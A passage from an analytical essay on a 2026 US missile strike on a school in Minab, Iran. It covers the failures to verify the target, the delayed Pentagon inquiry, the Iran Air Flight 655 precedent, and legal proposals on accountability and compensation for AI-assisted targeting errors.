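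This also explains how officials could blame too much trust in AI while others said that AI could have prevented the strike. A command can rely heavily on software to plan attacks but hardly use it to check them. Some targeting experts now want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. That would probably have flagged the school in Minab. It would be less reliable where maps are poor, since a village school missing from the map would not be flagged.

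### Which checks were possible from outside Iran?

The duty to take feasible precautions varies with the time and resources available. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile this duty with the use of data that was years out of date, given that the target was a fixed building and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images.

Most of the useful checks did not require a presence at the site, although American troops could not walk past the school, and before the war the United States could not easily have kept a drone over an Iranian naval base for eight hours, as it did over Kabul.

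| Check | What it could have revealed | Required a person in Minab? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and recent satellite images | The fence, the entrances and the sports field | No |
| Searching the web and business listings | A school at that location | No |
| Reading the analyst's 2019 note | That the site had changed | No |
| Studying images from several weekday mornings | Families arriving and leaving | No, though satellites might pass at the wrong time |
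| Asking a local resident | Who used the building, and at what hours | Usually, unless someone could phone |

Distance is a weak excuse for the Minab strike, because the attackers only needed to learn what a building was. The analysts in Kabul needed to learn who a driver was, and more video would not have told them. If the first three checks had still left some doubt about the building in Minab, the law's presumption that a school is civilian would have required the attackers to spare it, and they could still have struck the rest of the base.

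Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This supports the view that better checks were feasible in February, when software for comparing satellite images already existed and an internet search needed no new technology. An improvement made after an accident does not, however, prove that the earlier practice was unlawful.

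Precautions also cover the timing of an attack, as the law professor Tom Dannenbaum noted about another American strike in Iran, in CISAC's *Tom Dannenbaum quoted for The New York Times on recent U.S. strikes*. In March, Human Rights Watch asked in *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) whether those responsible should have known that a school was there and would be full before midday. An officer who knew that there was a school on the block, but not which building it was, would have had a good reason to wait until night. Waiting could have saved nearly everyone, even with the wrong building on the target list, but someone first had to find out that there was a school.

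Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit, or whether the attackers had programmed all the missiles in advance. If the missiles arrived within seconds of each other, nobody could have intervened. If several minutes passed, the attackers might have had time to divert the next one, but only if they had learned that children were inside. The school was phoning parents by then, but the planners probably had, at best, an image of a damaged building. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, though this does not mean that it knew in time to stop the later missiles.

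Customary law also required Iran to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as it feasibly could, and Iran appears to have done this badly. The host of the legal blog Lawfire, introducing Boothby's guest post *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), asks why the Iranians would put a school next to a military facility. But Iran's failure did not release the United States from its own duty to verify the target. That failure would matter more if the children had died from a blast at the base. If the UN mission is right, they died because the attackers had put the school itself on the target list.

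### A mistake or recklessness?

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) explains that the mission based this finding on a reckless failure to verify the target. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) also reports that the investigators considered US forces reckless.

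Some lawyers unsympathetic to the American case think the mission argued this poorly. Rona writes that it could have said more to make its case convincing. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticizes the mission's reasoning, though its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. "Indiscriminate" is also an awkward word for a missile aimed at one building. The mission could reply that Additional Protocol I counts an attack as indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and that a school is not one.

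According to Just Security, the facts fall short of a war crime. The crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appears to have known the building was a school. Command responsibility is also unlikely, in its view, unless someone had specifically warned the commanders that the building was misclassified. But its analysis does identify a breach of the separate duty to take precautions, which does not require intent to hit a school.

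The database warnings are therefore probably the most important evidence still missing. A commander who dismissed a warning attached to the school's own entry could fairly be called reckless. If the same warning appeared on hundreds of old entries, the commander would have known less about the school but more about the list as a whole. Suppose 500 of the targets had the warning and 1 percent of those sites had become civilian. A commander who approved them all without rechecking them would have been accepting about five strikes on civilian buildings, much as the Israeli commanders who relied on Lavender reportedly accepted its error rate. Unlike them, this commander might never have measured the rate, and could truthfully say that nobody had told them about a school.

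## After Minab: the inquiry, the demands and the precedent of Iran Air Flight 655

The Pentagon's investigators have probably read any warning attached to the school's entry in the target database. They interviewed service members involved in the strike, and the general in charge submitted a first version of the report in April 2026. The Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December. Public information about fault therefore comes from leaks, politicians, and outsiders who could not visit the site.

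### The denial and the first findings

In early March President Trump accused Iran of hitting the school, though the US military already had reason to doubt this. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official who said the military knew when the news broke that it had carried out strikes in the area, but took time to verify that a school had been hit. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), an account from Iranian state media, reports that officials involved in the inquiry said the United States knew within hours that it was responsible.

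On March 5 Reuters reported that, according to the first leaked internal findings, US forces were likely responsible. On March 10 a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report. A week after the Reuters report, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

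Trump kept changing his account. The Jerusalem Post reports that after American media identified the missile as a Tomahawk, he claimed that Iran had Tomahawks too, and NPR quotes him calling them "very generic" weapons. In mid-June he came close to an admission, telling reporters in France that "mistakes are made" and "nobody did that on purpose" (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). A week later he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated."

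The concession Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command made in May gave the families little practical help while the president denied American responsibility, because a government is unlikely to apologize or pay for something its leader says it didn't do.

### Who got to review the strike

A battle damage assessment normally has three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such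 importance.

One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control." A year earlier, a third-stage review by the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The review reached the press, and the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job. A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying the formal inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because an incident this serious needed an investigator from outside Central Command with no ties to any agency that might have had a role in the strike.

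The official has a point about the DIA, because the wrong entry for the school was in its own database and the agency would have been partly reviewing itself. But a third-stage review does not assign blame, and one source said analysts could have done the review while the investigators held their interviews.

The official's concern for independence also conflicts with how the report was handled. The general who led the inquiry came from outside Central Command but had to submit the findings to it, and Central Command had both directed the war and commissioned the investigation. It has held the report since April. The official said the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That may be true, but a command that may be at fault should not decide when the investigation is finished.

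On May 19 Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished. It had been "complex," he said, because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle 2026). His own command had received the findings about a month earlier. The location may have made the site harder to study, but most of what the investigators needed was in American databases and American officers' memories.

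Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews. Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid the same mistake.

In October the Pentagon's reasons for delay became harder to believe, because a need for more analysis wouldn't explain tying the report's release to an election. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the November 3 midterms at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes an analyst who joked that the administration didn't want to remind voters of the killings.

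### Congress and Hegseth's travel budget

Congress can use its control of the Pentagon's budget to press for documents, though it can't court-martial anyone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's office to 25 percent of its travel funds until he handed over several overdue documents. These included the "unredacted civilian harm investigations" of Minab and of three strikes in Yemen in 2025, with all the supporting documents. Senators from both parties backed the travel provisions, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House committee's bill also required reporting on the Minab investigation, according to the committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*.

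On July 13 more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to Hegseth and Cooper. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the senators wanted the military to finish the investigation, brief Congress, and publish an unclassified version within a week. They also asked for a plan of specific changes to prevent another such strike. A Pentagon official replied, "The investigation is ongoing." The week passed without a release. Some Republicans were also dissatisfied. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress hadn't been given enough information and that he expected a full report.

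Congress's previous defense bill had also withheld some of the travel budget, until lawmakers received unedited videos of American attacks on alleged drug boats. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Hegseth was due to provide a video to the two armed services committees. But he refused to release that footage to the public, and by June 2026 the Senate committee was again demanding unedited video of the boat strikes. If the provision worked the same way for Minab, a few dozen lawmakers would learn who had ignored the database warnings, but the families would not. The senators' letter would do more for the families than the bill, because it asked for a public version.

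On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a defense bill negotiated from its own version and the House's. Defense Daily reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, so from January they will lead the committees that oversee the Pentagon. They will then have more forceful ways to get the report, through hearings and subpoenas, though the administration could fight a subpoena in court for a long time.

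### What Iran, the UN and rights groups asked for

Iranian officials called the strike a war crime, and Iran made the dead a national symbol. Its soccer players arrived at the World Cup wearing gold "#168" pins, a reference to the official death toll, and the delegation negotiating a pause in the war named itself "Minab 168."

The name is the clearest public link between the school and the talks. On June 14 Trump said the two countries had reached a deal opening the Strait of Hormuz, according to ABC News. There seems to be no public evidence that the terms covered the school, or that the United States has offered money to Iran or to any family. Iran's negotiators may have had higher priorities, such as an end to the bombing, and a dispute over the school with a president who denied responsibility would have made those harder to achieve.

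Six UN experts wrote to the US government in July, and the UN's fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had committed a war crime. Neither the experts nor the mission can compel a government to respond or pay compensation, and the administration has not publicly accepted the mission's finding.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded to the first leaks in March by calling for reform and accountability within the US military. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) gave the fullest list of demands. It urged the Pentagon to publish an inquiry that covered its use of AI, restore the civilian-harm program, and ensure reparations for the families. It also called for prosecutions wherever there was enough evidence. So far the military has tightened its target checks, and the Pentagon's policy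 chief has proposed rehiring some of the civilian-harm staff. These steps could protect people in future strikes but do not help the families in Minab.

Amnesty International USA also criticized Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in choosing targets in Iran. He said that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines anyway, because "a human made that final call, not Claude." A brief glance at the screen would meet that standard, since it does not require the person giving final approval to check carefully. Amodei's answer also means that Anthropic can't help establish what happened. Only the Pentagon can say what its software showed the people who approved the strike.

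The families have had the least chance to ask for anything. A Minab resident told the Associated Press that all the parents had to attend a state funeral three days after the strike, whatever their religion or ethnicity. Some of the pupils were children of officers on the neighboring base, but many came from Iran's mostly Sunni Baluch minority, which the government often represses. Families feared retribution if they spoke out, and Iran reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media. The relatives of Zemari Ahmadi, killed by the American drone strike in Kabul, could give interviews and have American lawyers represent them, but a parent in Minab who wanted to negotiate with the United States would have to worry about retribution from the Iranian government.

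### Building a record from outside

Researchers established what the building was, what hit it, and who most of the dead were, even though they had no access to the site. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war.

Archived copies of the school's own website helped to identify the building, and old satellite images showed when it had been separated from the base. In the images, NPR found a second civilian building that was also hit, a public health clinic that was walled off from the base around 2024 and opened in 2025. Although the clinic has received much less attention than the school, it is useful evidence about the target list. If the military's satellite images were seven years old, as the New York Times reported, they could have shown the school's separate entrances but not the clinic's wall. Even a careful reviewer using those images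 would still have approved the strike on the clinic, so the inquiry should explain both mistakes.

Analysts identified the Tomahawk partly from footage and photographs that Iranian state media released. The photographs show missile parts on a table and are weak evidence by themselves, because a government at war could have brought the parts from somewhere else. The footage is stronger evidence because outsiders could compare its landmarks with satellite images. The Pentagon's preliminary finding then confirmed the identification.

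The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from satellite images, video and interviews with people in contact with the families. News that bombs were falling on Tehran reached the school after about 9:40 a.m. Teachers began calling parents on landlines, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. A father who lived nearby collected his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift. They told him their own father was coming, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

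The argument that the Americans had time to divert the later missiles depends on accounts that the principal called parents after the first hit. This timeline weakens that argument, because if the calls began before any missile arrived, all the missiles could have landed within seconds.

Establishing who had died was the hardest task. Doctors estimated on the first evening that they had at least 108 bodies, but many were in pieces. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and soon settled on 168, without publishing a list of names. The Associated Press gives 168 as the total death toll, while Cohen reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and another 14 adults.

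Airwars spent months searching public sources and identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. It estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured.

A list of names is more useful than a total because other people can check it. A relative can report a mistake, a journalist can match a name to a grave or a funeral notice, and someone will usually notice a duplicate. A claims office would also need the names of the dead before it could pay their heirs. But Iran controls most of the information from Minab, so Airwars may have missed families who never appeared in public sources.

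Outsiders can learn very little about the decision to strike. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says that classification makes targeting mistakes hard to investigate and that AI could make this harder. Bo also says that targeting platforms can let planners choose datasets and can flag old data. If planners used such a platform for the strike on Minab, a record of its settings could show whether someone had chosen the old data, and the military would hold that record.

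### Iran Air Flight 655

The United States has paid Iranian families for a deadly mistake before. On July 3, 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, the capital of the province that includes Minab. Seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

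The ship's combat system, Aegis, which combined radar and other data to track aircraft, recorded a plane that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending toward them and transmitting a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The operator had left the equipment set to read signals from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, so the military code may have come from another aircraft there.

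Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, but the Aegis system may have contributed to the error. According to a later theory, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number when the Vincennes and a nearby ship combined their data, and reassigned the old number to an American plane that was descending far away. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the American plane instead of the airliner.

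The US government at first gave a false account, as it later did of Minab. On the day of the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the airliner had been descending and was outside its commercial corridor. Fogarty's report showed that both statements were wrong. No one was punished. Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but the defense secretary declined to issue it, and the Navy later gave the ship's captain a medal.

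Some relatives sued in the United States. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed their claims against the government and the companies that built Aegis, ruling that American law bars such suits over combat, even when the target was a mistake.

Iran sued the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, relying mainly on treaties that protect civil aviation. The United States objected in 1991 that the court had no jurisdiction, and the judges scheduled hearings on that objection for September 1994. A month before the hearings, the two governments asked for a postponement because they had begun to negotiate. They settled in February 1996 and ended the case.

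The United States expressed "deep regret" but admitted no legal liability. It agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. At those rates, the total corresponds to 164 wage earners and 84 others. The average was about $249,000 per victim, roughly 40 times what the United States later offered for each death at the Kunduz hospital.

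### Why the United States settled

Iran's lawsuit may have won the families little extra money. In 1989 the United States reportedly offered $250,000 for each wage earner and $100,000 for each of the other victims. With the same 164 earners and 84 others, that comes to $49.4 million. The settlement, more than six years later, was 25 percent higher, but American consumer prices had risen by about as much, so the families received roughly the same value.

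The case kept the claim alive and gave both governments a reason to settle before the hearings. If the hearings had gone ahead, the United States might have lost on jurisdiction and then faced a public trial of its Navy's conduct. Iran might have lost and received nothing. The two governments were also already dealing with each other at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981 to resolve older financial disputes. The $131.8 million agreement that settled the airliner case included $70 million for some of the banking claims there, so each government could present the payment for the airliner as one part of a larger exchange.

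The table compares the conditions that helped in 1996 with those in the Minab case.

| | Iran Air Flight 655 | Minab, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Admission that the US fired | By the president, the same day | By an admiral, in part, while the president denied it |
| Official findings made public | After 47 days | None |
| Offer to pay families | Announced after eight days | None known |
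| Court that might rule against the US | International Court of Justice | No obvious one |
| Names of the dead | Airline's passenger list | 157 names collected by Airwars |
| Fighting between the two countries | Ended within weeks | Strikes still under way in July, after an April ceasefire |
| Other disputes to settle together | Banking claims | War damage, sanctions and shipping |

The biggest legal difference from the Flight 655 case is the lack of an available court. The aviation treaties that Iran used in 1989 do not cover an attack on a school. Iran also invoked a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States that allowed either country to bring disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the Trump administration announced in 2018 that it was leaving the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States no longer accepts the court's general jurisdiction either.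 Iran would struggle to bring a case about Minab without US consent, and the United States faces no pressure from an upcoming hearing.

President Reagan offered to pay the families of those killed on Flight 655 before Iran had sued anyone. His government still insisted that the captain had acted properly, and it didn't restore relations with Iran. Paying the Minab families therefore doesn't require a court, a peace treaty or an admission of guilt, although it does require the current president to stop denying that the missile was American. The change of power in Congress makes such a reversal somewhat more likely, since publishing the inquiry would make the denial very hard to maintain.

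The cost would be small for the US government. At the 1996 rates, with no adjustment for inflation, payments for the 123 children and 34 adults on Airwars' list would total $28.65 million if all the adults had earned wages. That is more than nine times the Pentagon's annual fund for ex gratia payments, so the money would probably need a separate agreement, as in 1996. At the Kunduz rate, the existing fund could cover all the payments.

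Getting the money to the right people would be harder than in 1996, when Iran and the United States had a court case, a passenger list and years of experience settling claims. The Iranian government, which some of the families have reason to fear, would probably want to control any payments in Minab. An agreement would need a neutral bank or organization to find the heirs and pay them directly. Such terms are most likely to come in a broader peace deal, where the two governments could again trade the families' claims along with larger ones, though the families' claims could also be the first that either government gives up.

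## Proposals for who should be punished and who should pay

Whether the families in Minab receive anything depends largely on what two governments find convenient. Legal scholars and legislators have proposed ways to make punishment and payment depend less on bargaining. Some want to extend criminal law to people who rely on bad software. Others would make the state pay even if no one committed a crime, or stop armies from investigating themselves.

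The proposals have no court cases to build on. Bo (2025) wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that no prosecutor had yet brought a case over a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon system (AWS) or any other AI-enabled targeting system.

### When the officer believed the machine

Suppose software scores a man as a militant, an officer believes the score and approves a strike on the man's house, and the strike kills a family with no connection to any armed group. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer meant to attack civilians or knew he was attacking them. An honest belief that the man was a militant defeats that charge. The belief apparently doesn't have to be reasonable, because the court's statute makes a mistake of fact a defense whenever the mistake means the accused lacked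 the required state of mind.

Some courts have accepted less than intent. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "willfully." In 2003, when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a general who had besieged Sarajevo, it read that word to include recklessness but not negligence. A reckless officer knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. On this reading, an officer who suspected that the score was wrong and still approved the strike could be guilty, but one who never thought about it would not be, which favors officers who ask no questions. Bo cites a 2008 decision in which ICC judges required direct intent for crimes of this kind, but expects courts in future trials to move toward asking what risks the accused could foresee.

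A prosecutor might do better to charge whoever set the policy. If 10 percent of a system's nominations are wrong, an officer who approves one can reasonably think that the man is probably a militant, but a commander who orders strikes on the whole list cannot think that everyone on it is. If the errors are independent, the chance that 44 strikes in a row all hit militants is below 1 percent (0.9 to the power of 44). Under the ICC's statute, a person knows of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events," and wrong strikes on this scale would seem to qualify. The defense would reply that the army directed none of the attacks at civilians because it aimed each one at a presumed militant. No court has had to choose between these arguments.

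Command responsibility would not make a careless general liable either. A commander can be liable if he merely should have known about a subordinate's crime, but a subordinate officer who made an honest mistake committed no crime.

Prosecution is easier when the AI's output was accurate and the commander knew what harm the strike would cause. Scharf and Bazzy describe an attack in Gaza in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whose location an experimental AI tool had estimated by analyzing his calls. The army went ahead despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings to be sure of killing him. The attack killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Launching an attack while knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is a separate war crime, and a commander who had heard those warnings could not defend himself by saying that he trusted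 the software.

National military law can also punish carelessness. American service members commit an offense if they neglect their duties, even when they intend no harm, so a court-martial could try an officer who approved targets without reading the files. But commanders in the same armed forces largely decide whether to bring such a charge.

A trial also needs the attacker's records, which show what the officer saw, and evidence of who died, which usually has to come from people near the site. A foreign court will often lack the records, and a prosecutor from the attacking country may be unable to reach the witnesses.

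### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, thinks critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate the importance of this gap. In a 2023 article to which Bo replies, Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealized human soldier, when real soldiers cling to first impressions, trust bad information and let their emotions affect their judgment. The law already leaves their honest mistakes unpunished. A soldier who mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no war crime, and neither does one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. For Heller, the gap created by machines matters only if it is larger than the one that exists when armies use only humans. He expects it to be smaller, because he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

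Bo agrees that the gap exists but argues that we don't have to accept it. Bo says prosecutors rarely bring cases over how armies conduct attacks because the law mainly punishes intended harm, governments lack the will to pursue anything else, and many people believe that some mistakes are inevitable. Governments could change the law, and voters could elect different governments. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on ordinary airstrikes, where the analyst may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate and the commander can say that the estimate looked sound, so "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible." When targeting uses software, they can blame that too.

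Bo also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors. There are no good statistics on how often human targeting teams make mistakes, so nobody can show that machines make fewer. When software nominates targets and people approve them, it is also hard to attribute a wrong strike to one or the other. Bo cites the "forced error," a mistake that a person makes but that earlier decisions made inevitable. An officer with 20 seconds per target and no access to the underlying intelligence will make errors of this kind.

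Heller is right that it makes no difference to a family whether a machine or a tired sergeant mistook their car for a tank. If software halved the number of wrong strikes, it would be perverse to reject it because nobody goes to prison for the rest. But a lower error rate may not reduce the number of wrong strikes if the army also attacks many more targets. The missing statistics also weaken Heller's forecast, and they equally weaken any confident claim that machines are worse.

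### Software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat AI systems as a commander's "digital subordinates." A commander's traditional duties are to train human subordinates properly, step in before they break the law, and discipline them if they do. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with the law of war and correcting its errors. Stepping in would mean monitoring the system and being able to halt it. Scharf and Bazzy accept that disciplining a machine is pointless, so investigators would use its records to find the people at fault and discipline them instead.

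Since a machine can't be deterred or punished, the label matters only for its effect on the commander. It would help by holding the commander to the "should have known" standard, which includes a duty to seek out reasonably available information. A general who never asked for a system's error rate could then be guilty for not asking, whereas under the intent standard his ignorance protects him.

Command responsibility still requires a crime by a subordinate. Software has no intentions, so it can't commit a crime that requires intent, even if it is called a subordinate. Judges would have to pretend that the software had a guilty mind before they could convict a commander for failing to control it. Under the ICC's statute, judges must construe crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy, and treating software as a subordinate is an analogy. Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article *A Weapon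 Is No Subordinate* makes this objection.

Legislators could make it an offense to use a targeting system without testing it in conditions similar to those where it will be used, learning its error rate and keeping a way to stop it. Prosecutors could prove most of this from test reports, orders and settings, which the attacker holds in its own country. They would still need to know that a strike had killed civilians, but they could show that the commander was careless without visiting the strike site.

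Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating software as a "digital co-perpetrator," so that people who knowingly rely on a risky system become accessories to the crimes it helps bring about. They build on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga supplied weapons and knew what the attackers were likely to do, but did not carry out the killings himself. The analogy fails for most AI-assisted mistakes because Katanga helped a group that meant to commit crimes, whereas analysts honestly trying to find militants have no such purpose. It would fit a technician who supplies target lists to a unit he knows is deliberately killing civilians, but existing law already covers that technician.

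Other scholars would go further and impose strict criminal liability, which requires no guilty mind. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake base their version on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal that made members of a criminal group liable for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine required foreseeability, and that the court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia refused to apply it. They are right to resist strict liability, because prison is a harsh response to an unavoidable mistake and the operator named in the log would probably be the first to face it.

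### War torts

Crootof supports the high bar for war crimes and thinks nobody should be criminally liable when no one acted willfully, but she objects that this leaves the victims of accidents with nothing. In a 2022 article she proposed "war torts." A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which an injured person can claim money without proving a crime. Under her proposal, a state would have to pay for serious harm its attacks cause to civilians, even if the attacks were lawful.

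The existing law of state responsibility is narrower. It doesn't require that any soldier be guilty of a crime, but someone has to show that the state's forces broke a rule, for example by skipping a feasible check. The evidence for that is usually classified. The claim also normally belongs to the victims' government, which may not pursue it and, as Crootof points out, may not pass any compensation on to the victims.

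The table shows which rules would probably apply to the officer who approved a strike on a house with only a family inside, depending on the officer's state of mind.

| The officer | Crime requiring intent | Crime requiring recklessness | Neglect of duty in national law | State responsibility | War torts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that only a family was there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
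| Suspected that the score was wrong, but did not check | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never thought about it, though checking was easy | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Made every feasible check and was still wrong | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An obvious objection is the cost. The Pentagon accepted that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. Paying their families the average amount that the United States paid for victims of Iran Air Flight 655 would have cost about $38 million, or roughly $80 million after inflation since 1996. That is about what the Pentagon's civilian-harm program cost each year at its height. In a large war, compensation for 20,000 civilian deaths would cost around $10 billion at the inflation-adjusted rate. A rich state could afford this, but it would have a strong reason not to sign a treaty that required it.

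War torts would supplement criminal law. Critics might still worry that payment would turn civilian deaths into an ordinary business expense, but an army that owes no compensation already pays nothing for those deaths. A more practical problem is that the treasury would pay, not the officers who chose the targets. Congress could charge payments to the budget of the command responsible, but the command would then have another reason to deny that the dead were civilians, so an independent claims office would have to decide who qualified.

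War torts, unlike state responsibility, would also give armies a financial reason to attack fewer targets. If an army makes 20 wrong strikes in every 1,000 even after every feasible check, it owes nothing for them under state responsibility, but it would have to pay for them under war torts. Attacking 5,000 targets instead of 1,000 would then multiply its payments by five. Making payments rise with the number of targets seems well suited to AI, since its main effect has been to increase that number.

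The hardest objection to paying the families of civilians killed in strikes is that a hostile government could inflate the death toll, pass off fighters as civilians, or put families next to its missile launchers to make each strike more expensive. A claims office could limit the fraud by requiring names and paying heirs directly. If a government puts a base next to a family's home, the office should not reduce the family's payment, since the family probably had no say. Requiring both sides to pay would help between states, because Iran, for instance, would owe money to the families of civilians its own missiles killed, but it would not help against al-Shabaab, which would be unlikely to pay anyone.

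Of the proposals, war torts would probably work best without access to the site, because a claimant would need to prove only whose weapon it was, who died and that the dead were civilians. Researchers established most of this for Minab from abroad. Doing so would be harder in rural Somalia, where many people have no internet access. A claims office could help claimants there by accepting credible local testimony unless the attacker produced evidence against it. If the attacker couldn't do so because it had nobody on the ground, the testimony would stand.

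States with large air forces are unlikely to accept such a treaty soon. Congress could do something similar on its own by amending the law on ex gratia payments to require the Pentagon to pay once an independent office confirms a civilian death.

### Suing the developer

American arms makers have unusual protection from lawsuits over defective products. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who had drowned in a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, which made it useless under water. The Supreme Court set out the government-contractor defense, under which a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The bar on suits over combat,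 which blocked the Flight 655 families' claims, is a separate obstacle.

Crootof argues that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects because contractors don't pay for them. Software that learns might weaken the *Boyle* defense. The government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but it is less clear what it would mean to approve precise specifications for a model whose developers can't predict its individual mistakes. A company that sells the Pentagon a commercial model may have no government design to point to. The duty to warn is worth keeping because it rewards developers for telling the army how often their software fails.

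Even without these defenses, a developer would often be the wrong defendant. Israeli intelligence built Lavender itself, and the army chose the score at which a man became a target. In Minab, the wrong information was in a government database. The strongest case would be against a company that knew its system's error rate was high and hid it. Lawyers could prove this from the company's files, but they would need the army's log to show that the error led to a particular strike, and evidence from the site to show whom the strike killed.

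Prosecuting programmers would be harder still. Scharf and Bazzy would count developers and procurement officers among the "invisible commanders" of a system, but a programmer who trained a model three years earlier usually can't order people to stop, as a commander in the legal sense can. Bo adds that a court might be unable to establish what caused an error if nobody can explain how the software reached its result.

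### What a supplier can refuse

Developers can also limit what their customers do. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work.

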